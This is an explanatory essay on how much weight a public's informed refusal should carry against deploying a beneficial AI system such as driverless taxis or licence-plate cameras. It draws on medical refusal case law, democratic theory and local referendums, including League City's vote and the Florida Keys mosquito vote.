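# Does the Public's Informed Refusal Count Against Deploying Beneficial AI?

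## What is informed refusal, and what would it mean for the public's to count?

Informed refusal is a no from someone who is able to decide, knows the main facts and is free of coercion. The idea comes from medicine. A patient who understands a treatment may turn it down even if it would save her life, and the doctor usually has to accept that. The public can be in the patient's position when a company or an agency has an AI system that would do good, and the people who would live with it know roughly what it is and say no. People disagree about how much that refusal should count.

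Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a town of 50,000 people. Based on its crash record in other cities, the company says the taxis would prevent about twenty injuries a year. The council posts a summary of the evidence to every household, hears the company and its critics, and holds a referendum. Nobody threatens the voters, and they reject the taxis by 12,000 to 9,000. The company is the *deployer*, the usual word for a company or public body that puts an AI system into use, and it must now work out what the vote means for its plans.

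Something close to this happened in November 2026 in League City, a suburb of Houston. In *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, Percival (2026) reports that residents voted 25,436 to 21,673, by an unofficial count, against keeping 55 AI-powered cameras that read number plates for the police. The benefit on offer was solved crimes, whereas in the imagined town it is avoided injuries. The mayor who put the question to voters had already told the council that the cameras "definitely work". But Percival notes that the ballot asked whether the cameras should keep running, not whether they help investigators, so a voter could believe that they help and still want them removed.

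Plato compared the public with a patient to argue for deference to experts. A sick man goes to the physician, he argued, so people who need governing should go to whoever is able to govern. Most people now reject both his politics and his medical ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, though usually for different reasons. A standard defence of democracy appeals to the combined wisdom of many voters, while informed consent lets one non-expert block what many experts recommend. The vocabulary of medical ethics has since reached city politics. Aisha Chughtai, vice president of the Minneapolis council, said she would support a ban on driverless cars because the city should not allow experimentation on residents, according to the Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*. Ruha Benjamin's *Informed Refusal*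 (2016) extended the term beyond the clinic to people who resist being conscripted into science and technology. Benjamin argued that individual autonomy is too narrow a foundation for such refusals and that they also need an account of justice.

### What makes a refusal informed

Bioethicists often break informed consent into five elements. Another reference article, also called *Informed Consent*, lists them as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Informed refusal has the same first four elements, but the person says no instead of consenting. Disclosure and comprehension both concern information, so these four elements can be grouped into three conditions: capacity, information and freedom from coercion.

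Capacity is the ability to make the decision at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* traces the idea to a notion of competence as "the ability to perform a task", where the task is deciding. A person can have this ability and still decide badly. Most of the adults who voted in the town clearly have it, but it is much less clear whether the town has it as a body.

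The information condition requires only the main facts, so there has to be a standard for which facts count as main. Medical law has tried three, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out: what professionals in the field conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values. A council can't tailor information to each of 50,000 residents, so the reasonable-person standard probably transfers best to a public. A reasonable resident would want to know how many injuries the taxis are expected to prevent, who produced the estimate, who pays after a crash, and what happens to the people who drive taxis now.

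Posting the leaflet does not mean that anyone understood it. Doctors face the same problem when patients refuse treatment. *Informed Refusal*, guidance from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, advises them to find out why, since the patient may simply have misunderstood the options or the cost. The council could likewise ask the no-voters for their reasons. Their refusal would meet the information condition if they knew the taxis' record and preferred human drivers anyway, but not if most of them thought that the taxis had hurt more people elsewhere than human drivers do and the record showed the reverse.

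The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly defines coercion as threatening a person who withholds consent with a serious loss, measured against either her present position or the one she is entitled to. A similar threat can push someone to refuse as easily as to consent. If a taxi firm threatened to sack any driver who voted for the driverless service, that would invalidate those drivers' refusals. A company that offered to resurface the roads in return for consent would be offering an inducement, which raises other problems but is not a threat.

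A refusal that fails one of these tests may still be binding. If a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a plain factual mistake, and there is no time to correct him, medical practice still forbids forcing the operation on him. Consent must be informed before it authorises anything, but a refusal of an intervention in one's own body often holds even when it is uninformed. It is an open question whether the same is true of a refusal of taxis on a public road, where the deployer doesn't touch anyone.

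Much of what passes for public refusal is not refusal in this sense. In the imagined town, 29,000 people cast no vote, some because they are children, and the company can infer very little from their silence. Silence can amount to consent where a convention makes it so, as when a patient agrees to an injection by letting the nurse approach with a syringe. Some philosophers think it fraudulent to read consent into silence where no such convention exists, and reading refusal into it seems no better. Non-use is ambiguous too, since a resident who never hails a driverless taxi may own a car. A resident who tells a pollster that she dislikes driverless taxis hasn't refused anything either, because a refusal answers a proposal and is given to someone who could act on it.

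### How much a refusal can count for

*Standing* is the claim that a refusal has on the person refused. It comes in three strengths.

A *hearing* is the weakest. The deployer must consider the refusal and answer it, but need not follow it. In the town, the company would have to read the objections and reply to them in public, but could then start the service.

A *presumption* is stronger, because the refusal stops the project unless the deployer meets stated conditions for overriding it. The taxis might stay out unless an independent auditor confirmed the figure of twenty injuries and the company compensated the drivers it displaced.

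A *veto* stops the project whatever the benefits. The taxis stay out even if the true figure is two hundred.

To *override* a refusal is to go ahead despite it after someone has expressed it. A hearing leaves the deployer free to override a refusal, a presumption allows it on conditions, and a veto rules it out. Surgeons who operate on an unconscious stranger don't override a refusal, because they couldn't ask the patient. A company that could have asked the town and chose not to hasn't overridden a refusal either, but its position is more awkward because this is true only because it never gave anyone the chance to refuse.

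Actual votes cover much of this range. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts both non-binding statements of opposition in Illinois and a rule in Grove City, Ohio, that sends large developments to voters for approval among the local measures on data centers that passed in November 2026. League City's ballot question on license plate cameras was worded as a nonbinding statement of preference, which is a hearing at most. But the council had unanimously resolved beforehand to abide by the result, which made the vote close to a veto. A majority no would oblige the city to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certification. *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Spurs, 2026) reported that the city was moving to end the program the day after the vote.

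The everyday word "veto" can mislead here, because a mayor's veto that the council can override has the strength of a presumption in the sense used above. Minneapolis council members passed rules that would have required human safety monitors inside robotaxis, and the mayor, Jacob Frey, vetoed them as a back-door ban. The council needed nine votes to override the veto and got seven, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

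The legal standing of a refusal can also differ from its moral standing. San Diego's transit board voted 12 to 1 to urge California to restore "the right of communities to vote" on whether autonomous vehicles may operate locally, the Times of San Diego (2026) reported. Those communities lacked that legal power, but their refusal might still have a strong or weak moral claim on the operator. A place's laws are some evidence of how people there have settled such questions in the past, but they don't determine how much moral weight a refusal should have.

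### Who refuses, who is exposed and who benefits

A patient who refuses an operation is also the person who would have faced its risks and received its benefits. In a town, these positions are divided among different people. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposed sorting everyone whom a risk concerns into three roles: risk-exposed, beneficiary and decision-maker. One person can hold several roles, and some combinations are ethically problematic. Refusers need a separate role in this scheme, because people can refuse without the power to decide, and not everyone who is exposed has refused.

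The refusers in the imagined town are the 12,000 who voted no. The exposed are everyone who uses its roads, including the 9,000 who voted yes, the children, and commuters from elsewhere who had no vote. Exposure includes job loss as well as crashes. Supporters of the Minneapolis rules said the city needed the rules to protect thousands of rideshare jobs, MPR News reported. A taxi driver who lives in the next town could lose her livelihood to a service she had no say in. The company's investors would benefit with hardly any exposure. A blind resident who could at last get around alone would also benefit, but she would share the road risk with everyone else.

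The main beneficiaries are the twenty or so people a year who would otherwise get hurt, and nobody can name them in advance. If injuries were spread evenly across the town's 50,000 residents, the 12,000 no-voters (24 percent) would suffer about five of those twenty, and people who never refused would suffer the other fifteen. Those fifteen injuries are a *third-party harm*, meaning a harm or lost benefit that a refusal causes to people who did not refuse. Medicine treats such harms as a limit on a patient's power to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the rule against treating an unwilling patient holds "absent severe jeopardy for third parties". A patient's refusal rarely comes near that limit, whereas a town's refusal of a safety measure will nearly always cause some third-party harm.

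How much third parties lose depends largely on whether the deployment is *separable*, meaning that the deployer can leave out people who refuse it while others accept it. A hospital that uses AI to help read scans can have a radiologist read an objecting patient's scan unaided and still use the software for other patients. A deployment that changes the labour market is not separable. Once most employers use AI for bookkeeping, wages and vacancies shift for every bookkeeper, including those who have never used it.

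Driverless taxis are only partly separable. Anyone can decline to ride in one, but people who use the roads cannot decline to share them with the taxis. Separability also depends on whether the company is leaving out individuals or whole towns. It cannot leave out 12,000 individuals scattered across the town, but it can leave out the town and serve its neighbour, in which case the 9,000 who wanted the service go without. In other cases, separation is technically easy but defeats the purpose. Police could delete the plates of every driver who objects to the cameras, but car thieves would then object to avoid being caught. When a deployment is inseparable, either decision leaves some people with an outcome they did not choose.

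### Benefit and alignment

A deployment is "beneficial" here if its expected good, added up over everyone it affects, exceeds its expected harm. Expected harm, a standard quantity in risk analysis, is the probability of a bad event multiplied by a measure of its severity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that the taxis prevent twenty injuries in a year and a one-in-ten chance that a software fault causes forty extra. The expected result is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 14 injuries prevented, so the service is beneficial by this measure.

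The definition is deliberately minimal. A deployment can be beneficial in total and still ruin some people, such as the drivers. The total also depends on what analysts count. They often measure an accident's severity by the number of deaths, and a different measure gives a different risk. A resident who cares most about lost jobs, or about cameras on every car, may accept every figure in the injury calculation but reject it as a summary of what is at stake.

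The question of standing is hard only if the benefit is real. If the taxis injured more people than they spared, the company would have good reason to stay away whatever standing the town's vote had. So it makes sense to assume first that the taxis would prevent twenty injuries, ask how much the refusal should count against that benefit, and then take up doubts about the number. Those doubts are serious, because the figure usually comes from the company that wants to sell the service.

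An *aligned system* is an AI system that reliably pursues what the people it serves want or would endorse. A deployment can be beneficial without one, since scan-reading software can be useful without pursuing anybody's wishes. Theories of alignment differ over whether "want" or "would endorse" is the right standard, and the two can conflict when the public refuses a deployment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the medical version, in which future patients may refuse interventions that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. The town's vote on the taxis could raise the same problem. For a system that went by what people want, the referendum result would be strong evidence against the taxis. But a system that went by what they would endorse might predict that, after five years of safer streets, most of the 12,000 would be pleased to have lost the vote.

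## Why does a patient's refusal bind a doctor even when treatment would help?

In medicine, a competent adult's refusal of treatment is usually binding. American and English courts developed this rule over about a century. Patients or their families lost several of the early cases that people now cite as victories for patients.

### How the courts built the rule

Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. When a doctor found a lump, she agreed to an examination under ether but, by her account, told the staff that there must be no operation. A surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene developed in her left arm and she lost some of her fingers. The doctors disputed her story, but the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital, so the appeal judges had to accept her account as true. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the Court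 of Appeals of New York wrote in *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914) that a mentally sound adult has a right to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and there is no time to ask. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the surgeons were not legally its servants.

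Cardozo classed operating without consent as trespass rather than negligence. To prove negligence, a patient has to show that the doctor fell short of proper care. Trespass requires only that the patient did not agree, so a surgeon can commit it even if the operation is flawless and helps the patient.

A doctor who respects a patient's refusal can still fail her by not explaining its risks. Rena Truman saw her family doctor, Claude Thomas, from 1963 to 1969. He testified that he often told her she needed a smear test, and that she turned it down at least twice because she could not afford it. He never explained what the test was for. She died of cervical cancer in 1970, aged 30, and experts testified that a test at any time between 1964 and 1969 would probably have found the tumour in time to save her.

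Her children sued, and the jury cleared Thomas. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict 4 to 3 because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether Thomas should have warned her. The majority held that when a patient declines a recommended test, the doctor must tell her the material risks of going without it. The children would still have to show that a proper warning would have changed their mother's mind. The majority would not make doctors liable simply for not doing the test, since the final decision is the patient's. Justice Clark, dissenting, thought doctors would end up spending most of their day explaining tests to healthy people.

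Nancy Cruzan could not tell her doctors whether she wanted treatment. A 1983 car crash in Missouri had left her in a persistent vegetative state, with reflexes but no sign of significant mental function, and a feeding tube kept her alive. Her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding. The main evidence of her wishes was that, about a year before the crash, she had told a housemate she would not want to live as a "vegetable". In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence of what she herself wanted, and that these remarks fell short. They reasoned that someone might later correct a mistaken decision to keep feeding her, but nobody could reverse her death.

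The majority called the right to refuse treatment "the logical corollary" of informed consent. But it assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution gives a competent person the right to refuse lifesaving food and water. It also said courts must balance a patient's liberty against the state's interests. In this report's terms, the American constitutional protection is therefore closer to a presumption than a veto.

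English judges have gone further. Ms B became paralysed from the neck down in February 2001 and could breathe only with a ventilator. She asked the hospital to switch it off. By August a psychiatrist had found her competent to decide, and the hospital accepted this, but her doctors could not bring themselves to turn the ventilator off. They offered instead to reduce its support over about three weeks, although her chance of learning to breathe unaided was at most 1 percent. She refused and went to court.

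In the High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss ruled that the hospital trust had been treating Ms B unlawfully since August 2001. The damages were £100, according to The Independent's *Miss B*. Butler-Sloss wrote that once a competent patient who knows the relevant facts has refused treatment, it is irrelevant that treatment would be in her best interests. Parliament later wrote part of this approach into law for England and Wales in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The Act requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision alone is not enough to treat her as unable to decide.

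### Why a patient can block a treatment but not demand one

JJ, a quadriplegic prisoner with no teeth, wanted his carers to feed him boiled sweets. He had capacity, and he accepted that he might choke to death. A therapist had judged the risk high, so the staff would give him only soft food, and he stopped eating in protest and lived on fluids. He was legally entitled to refuse food and to refuse resuscitation in advance, so if he choked on a sweet, the carer who had fed it to him could not give him CPR.

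In *JJ v Spectrum Community Health* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that JJ could not make staff feed him sweets. A patient may choose any treatment on offer, even one the doctor thinks ill-advised, or refuse them all, but he cannot compel a clinician to provide something the clinician considers unsafe. JJ's barrister argued that Ms B had compelled clinicians in this way when she made unwilling doctors turn off her ventilator. Lady Justice King answered that Ms B had ended a treatment, which is a kind of refusal.

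An earlier appeal, *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005), shows that a patient's demand for treatment can underscore a duty to provide it but doesn't create that duty. Burke feared that doctors would one day stop feeding him by tube against his wishes. The judges said that a hospital normally has to keep feeding a patient who wants to live, but that this duty arises because the hospital has taken him into its care.

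The usual explanation for the asymmetry is that a refusal only requires other people to leave the patient alone, whereas a demand requires someone to do something for him. JJ's carers had their own reasons to say no to his demand, since they might have faced prosecution if he died, and his consent would have been no defence under the care regulations. The distinction is not always clear, because a refusal can also require a doctor to act. Ms B's refusal required a doctor to turn off her ventilator, which some of the staff looking after her saw as killing her. The High Court dealt with this by letting doctors decline to carry out a refusal themselves, as long as they find others who will.

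### Two grounds for the rule

The welfare ground for binding doctors is that patients are usually the best judges of their own good. Even a surgeon who knows the survival rate knows less than the patient about what survival would be like for her. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders can, and that society will probably get it wrong when it interferes in purely personal conduct. Ms B's hospital fits his description. The three-week programme might have left her to die in discomfort, and the judge concluded that it was designed to help the staff rather than her.

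The other argument, the self-government ground, is that a person's body is hers to govern, even if she governs it badly. Mill also wrote that the individual is sovereign over her own body and mind, but he ultimately based this on utility, so for him the two arguments were connected. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg separated them in *Harm to Self* (1986). He modelled personal sovereignty on that of a state, which doesn't lose its right to run its own affairs just because a neighbour would run them better.

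The two grounds usually lead to the same conclusion, but they lead to different conclusions when the doctor is known to be right. For example, a patient might refuse to have her appendix out even though everyone agrees that the operation would save her and that, by her own values, she would be better off alive.

A defender of the welfare ground could argue that doctors who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so a firm rule against overriding patients saves more of them from bad treatment than it harms. This is more persuasive than replying that doctors are right only about the medicine, and not about the patient's values. That is often true, and the High Court warned doctors that a puzzling refusal may reflect "a difference in values rather than an absence of competence", but in this example the doctor is right about the patient's values too.

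The argument that a refusal binds because doctors can be wrong depends on how often confident doctors are mistaken. If a method had a long, independently checked record of predicting which patients would be glad of treatment, the argument would be very weak. Doctors would then have reason to consider a patient's refusal, or perhaps to follow it by default, but hardly to treat it as binding.

The self-government ground explains why a refusal binds even when treatment would help, because it doesn't depend on the patient being right. It also fits what English judges have said. In a 1993 case that the High Court quoted, Lord Mustill wrote that a doctor may not proceed against a patient's objection even if the bad outcome "is plain to all, including the patient". Butler-Sloss told Ms B that she would have a lot to offer the community if she reconsidered, but still ruled in her favour.

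The self-government ground also explains more easily why a patient's refusal binds carers when a demand does not. JJ called choosing his food "my last shred of humanity and dignity", and he probably knew better than anyone how much a boiled sweet mattered to him. If refusals got their force from that knowledge, his demand should have had a similar force. On the self-government ground, it lacked that force because his authority over his own body did not extend to what his carers did. A defender of the welfare ground could still say that the carers' interests outweighed his.

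Basing the duty to respect a refusal on self-government also has a drawback, because it can require a doctor to stand by while a patient dies of a choice that is bad by the patient's own standards. Mill would still seize a man about to step onto a bridge he didn't know was unsafe, because the man does not want to fall into the river, and Feinberg allowed others to step in when a choice was not voluntary enough. Courts also guard against mistaken refusals by expecting doctors to give patients the relevant facts before relying on a refusal.

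A more important problem here is that the sovereignty ground covers so little. It explains why nobody may cut a patient open against her will, but it is much less clear that anyone is sovereign over a public road or a labour market. The welfare ground extends to those more easily, since residents know a good deal about their own streets, but it no longer supports a refusal when those who favour deployment have good enough evidence.

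### Where a refusal stops binding

A refusal binds only if the patient has the capacity to make it. Ms B's lawyers did not contest the earlier finding that she lacked capacity between April and August 2001, and the judge held the ventilation unlawful only from August. Doctors may mistake the refusal itself for proof of incapacity. One expert argued that Ms B could not make an informed choice because she had never tried a spinal rehabilitation unit. The judge rejected this because patients often cannot experience a treatment before choosing, and the expert's view would mean that nobody could ever refuse rehabilitation. A company makes much the same argument when it says residents cannot really refuse its product until they have lived with it.

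Parents have less power to refuse treatment for a child than for themselves. On this point, American courts often cite *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a child labour case. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, had let the nine-year-old girl in her care offer religious magazines on the street. The Supreme Court upheld her conviction, reasoning that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of children too young to choose. Courts have since applied that reasoning when parents refuse blood transfusions for their children.

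Danger to other people is the limit on refusal that matters most for a public. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, and the state fined him five dollars. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the law. In *Cruzan*, the Court later described that decision as balancing his liberty to decline the vaccine against the state's interest in preventing disease.

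The Court let the state fine Jacobson under the statute for refusing vaccination during an epidemic, but it did not authorise anyone to vaccinate him by force. The highest court in Massachusetts had already said that officials had no such power. The Supreme Court also indicated that the law should not apply to an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous, and that judges could intervene if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety required. Jacobson's refusal also endangered other people, because he might catch smallpox and pass it on, whereas a patient who refuses a treatment that would have helped nobody else poses no such danger.

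### Can a patient refuse medical AI?

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They gave three reasons: doctors help patients form and act on their own preferences, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may have rational concerns about how AI will affect society once health care depends on it. If the third reason is accepted, a patient could refuse even an accurate system because of its wider effects, which seems somewhat like voting on whether health care should use AI.

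*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply to them, accepts the right but rejects the defence based on patients' rational concerns, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. It bases the right on autonomy and social pluralism instead. It limits the right where honouring it would force a doctor to give harmful or futile treatment, cost too much, or deprive other patients of adequate care.

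The right to refuse surgery has no comparable limit on cost. Refusing AI differs because the patient usually still wants a diagnosis, so she is also asking for a person to provide it. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, separate the refusal from the request. They give substantial weight to a patient's wish to keep a language model away from her data or from decisions about her, but much less to a claim that the hospital must maintain a parallel service without AI. They also doubt that refusing a model is much like refusing a treatment, because patients have strong claims over what doctors do to their bodies and weaker ones over the tools doctors use to think. Refusing a model may be closer to objecting to a trainee taking part in an operation.

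It is hard in practice to say where a patient's right to refuse ends. She can refuse a treatment for any reason, including that AI recommended it. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* finds it less clear that she can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse her tissue samples, which it can do without touching her.

Even if patients had a recognised right to refuse AI, it would be worth little without an alternative. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* limits this right to cases where there is a clinically reasonable option without AI. In a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, many respondents would let patients reject AI even when that was unwise, but several wondered whether patients would still have a real choice. One asked what would happen if AI routinely read scans and people lost the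 skill. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) argue for a right to a second opinion that need not come from a physician. This would be easier to provide but would not satisfy someone who wants no AI at all.

The legal basis for refusing medical AI is patchy. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, written before 2025, found no explicit right against automated medical decisions at the EU or Council of Europe level. A proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights would create one, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reported that Ploug and co-authors were still calling in 2025 for patients to have a right to give or withdraw consent to AI diagnosis. Temsah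 and colleagues note that European data-protection and AI law can protect some interests in human oversight, depending on the technology and how much people are involved. They advise clinicians to find out what the patient objects to, tell her which uses can be avoided, and respect her preference where that is safe and feasible.

### What gives an individual's refusal its force

Ms B's refusal was about as strong as a refusal can be. She made the decision herself, whereas judges had to infer Nancy Cruzan's wishes from a few remarks. The ventilator acted on Ms B's body, unlike software that reads a tissue sample in a laboratory. She would also bear nearly all of the consequences of her refusal, which was not true of Jacobson. She was asking people to stop doing something, whereas JJ was asking them to start. The hospital could honour her wish without changing how it treated anyone else. She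 could change her mind until someone switched the machine off, and the judge stressed that her past decision did not bind her.

A group might have only some of these features, and which ones it has affects the case for honoring its refusal. The argument from self-government relies mainly on a single person deciding about her own body. Unless a town can govern its streets in something like the way a person governs her body, its refusal has to rest more on the argument that residents know their own good, which weakens when the deployer is known to be right.

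## Can a public refuse in the way one person can?

Ruha Benjamin used three cases to argue that individual autonomy is too narrow a foundation for refusal. One comes from an American clinic for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, where she shadowed staff in 2005. Sethe Hart brought her granddaughter Destiny there and said no whenever staff invited the girl to join a study. When a specialist recommended an inhaler, Hart had Destiny exercise instead, and predicted that the doctors would credit the inhaler once Destiny's breathing improved. Staff worried about patients' "trust" and "compliance", but Hart refused because she had seen other children grow run-down and blamed the procedures they had been through.

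In 2010 the journal *Nature* published the genomes of four Khoisan people from southern Africa and of Archbishop Desmond Tutu. Every participant had consented, in writing or on video, and three university ethics boards had approved the study. Nobody had asked the councils that represent the San communities. San leaders objected to this and to the paper's description of them as hunter-gatherers, a label that carries a stigma. At a workshop in 2013, council members asked geneticists whether later researchers would have to seek San consent again. The geneticists doubted it, because they could not control what other people did with public data.

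Benjamin's British case began in 2009, when the UK Border Agency started testing the DNA, hair and nails of some asylum seekers, mostly East Africans, to check where they came from. Giving samples was officially voluntary, but caseworkers could hold a refusal against an applicant's credibility, which Benjamin calls coercive. Applicants who refused risked deportation, so the objections she could record were what she calls "secondhand refusals", made by refugee advocates and scientists.

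The San case is the most relevant to refusal by a public. Informed consent protects a person who doesn't want to give a sample, but it did nothing for the San who gave no sample and still had their people described in *Nature*. In *Informed Refusal*, Benjamin wants institutions to take up the concerns of possible research subjects long before recruiting them, and to ask whether they themselves deserve trust instead of why people withhold it. She also warns against treating resistance as good in itself. But her cases don't show how a group should arrive at a refusal, or what it owes to members who disagree, such as the four Khoisan people who said yes.

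### What happens if everyone has a veto

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent does not carry over from medicine to decisions about whole groups. One of his reasons is that in medicine anyone whose consent is required can block a procedure by refusing, and it isn't realistic to give that power to everyone an engineering project affects.

A simple calculation supports his claim. Suppose a project affects 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Roughly one project in 23,000 would go ahead, even though 990 people would support a typical project. For a project to have an even chance of going ahead, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about 1 in 1,400, or about 1 in 72,000 in a town of 50,000.

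Neighbours talk to each other and read the same news, so their refusals aren't independent. This makes it somewhat more likely that nobody refuses. But one objector can still block a project, and anyone who knows this has a reason to hold out for payment. Individual vetoes work much better in small groups. With ten people, each with the same 1 percent chance of refusing, nobody refuses about 90 percent of the time.

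A universal veto would also apply to risks that already exist. Human drivers expose everyone in the imagined town to a danger that many residents never agreed to, so requiring unanimous consent would forbid the existing traffic as well as the driverless taxis. Applying the rule only to new risks would avoid this, but would favour whatever happened to come first.

Hansson had two further reasons. It is often impossible to say exactly who belongs to the affected group. And consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, whereas he thought the public should take part in the whole decision, including the design of alternatives. He considered this reason the most important. The voters who rejected the taxis might have accepted a service that ran only at night, or one that came with new jobs for the drivers, but neither option was on the ballot.

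Benjamin and Hansson disagree less than they seem to, because both want people involved before the plan is fixed. Hansson's point about finished proposals is a better argument against relying on a referendum alone than for ignoring one. Residents who may comment on a design but can't turn it down have little to bargain with. Hansson accepted that informed consent may suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees, where the company can often leave out one person without leaving out the rest.

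### Where a majority gets its authority

Majority voting removes the paralysis, because the project still goes ahead if about ten people in 1,000 refuse. But when a majority refuses, its refusal also binds the people who wanted the project. In the imagined town, 12,000 voters kept the taxis away from 9,000 others. When Ms B refused her ventilator, by contrast, she didn't take one away from anyone who wanted one.

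Each of the 12,000 may have authority over her own body, but combining that authority doesn't give them authority over a road they share with the other 9,000. Their refusal must therefore rest on the majority's right to decide for everyone, which has to come from democracy.

Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, bases that right on equality in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People disagree about what is just, and everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests and experience. If one side acts on its own judgement, the others have good reason to think that their interests count for less. An equal vote settles the matter, and everyone can see that it treats them as equals. If a taxi company launched despite a binding referendum because it was sure of its injury figures, it would be putting its own judgement above the residents', which on Christiano's account would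 be wrong even if the figures were accurate.

He also argues that a majority loses its authority if its decision denies some people's equal standing, for example by taking away their votes or basic liberties, and that its authority is weaker over a minority that loses nearly every vote. Keeping taxis off the road doesn't seem to deny anyone's equal standing. But the blind resident who hoped to travel alone might have a complaint if her neighbours regularly outvoted disabled people on transport.

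David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives more weight to how well the procedure works. A jury's verdict binds even when the jury is mistaken, partly because trials do better than chance at finding the truth. Estlund thinks democratic decisions bind for a similar reason, provided the procedure is also acceptable from every reasonable point of view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a central defence of democracy to the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows how a crowd can be more reliable than its members. If 1,001 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 51 percent chance of getting it right, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time. With 21,000 voters, the figure rises to 99.8 percent. But if each of those 21,000 has only a 49 percent chance, the majority is right just 0.2 percent of the time. Estlund doesn't rely on the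 theorem, and it would only weakly support the town's vote, because people who read the same leaflet aren't independent and nobody can be sure whether their chance of being right is above 50 percent.

Estlund also explains how an authority can bind people who never accepted it. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a crash and tells the uninjured passengers to help the others. One replies that he never agreed to take her orders. Estlund holds that it is wrong of him not to agree, so her authority binds him anyway. The same reasoning could bind the 9,000 yes-voters, if it would be wrong of them to reject a fair vote as the way to decide.

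Estlund's argument is about refusing to accept an authority, and the company has no authority over the town. A supporter of the taxis therefore can't use it to show that the town's refusal is also void because the town was wrong to refuse a service that prevents injuries. Estlund replies "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" to experts who think that their knowledge entitles them to rule.

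Both accounts support a presumption in favor of the town's refusal, not a strict veto. The authority that makes the refusal binding also allows the town to reverse it next year. It may also allow a state legislature, which answers to a larger public, to overrule the town, whereas no assembly of patients can outvote Ms B. The company is a party to the dispute, so it can't override the refusal just because it finds its own case convincing. To the company, the vote might look much like a veto. If the town never had the power to decide about taxis, as the communities around San Diego did not, then democratic authority lies mainly with the state, and the town's vote has a weaker claim.

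### Who belongs to the public that decides

A vote can't settle who should vote, because someone would first have to choose the electorate for that vote. A common answer is the *all-affected principle*, which says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The Swedish philosopher Munthe (1997) described people who reason this way about nuclear power. They think Swedes may accept its risks for themselves through their own politicians, but may not expose Danes who never agreed.

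Robert Goodin's "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) concludes that the principle comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything. Who is affected depends on what the voters choose, so the electorate can't be drawn up from the result. It has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect, and everyone affected by the choice of which options to vote on. Since that is impractical, Goodin also considers limiting what a group may do to outsiders and making it compensate them.

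The principle applies equally to those who would gain from a project and those it would endanger, though people often invoke it on behalf of the second group. A wider electorate for the taxis would include both the driver in the next town who might lose her job and the commuters whom safer roads would protect. When a project's risks are concentrated in one place and its benefits are spread widely, enlarging the electorate tends to favour the project.

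In November 2016, two electorates in the Florida Keys voted on releasing genetically modified mosquitoes. The British company Oxitec wanted to release three million males in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West. Most of their offspring would die, which should shrink the local population of the species that carries dengue and Zika. According to the O'Neill Institute's *genetically modified mosquitoes the key to eliminating zika*, federal regulators had approved the trial, but many residents objected, so the local mosquito control district put one question to Key Haven and another to Monroe County, which covers the whole of the Keys.

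Key Haven voted against the mosquito test by 419 to 224, while the county voted for it by 23,218 to 16,912 (Roen, *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*). Key Haven's votes would have made up less than 2 percent of a combined count. Mila De Mier, who led the campaign against the test, lived a few miles outside Key Haven. Her petition had more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Keys, so most signatories must have lived elsewhere.

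Both votes were nonbinding, but most members of the mosquito control board had said they would respect them, the Cayman Compass reported. The board then voted 3 to 2 to approve a contract with Oxitec, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. Oxitec gave up the Key Haven site and, in 2021, released a newer strain on other islands in the county.

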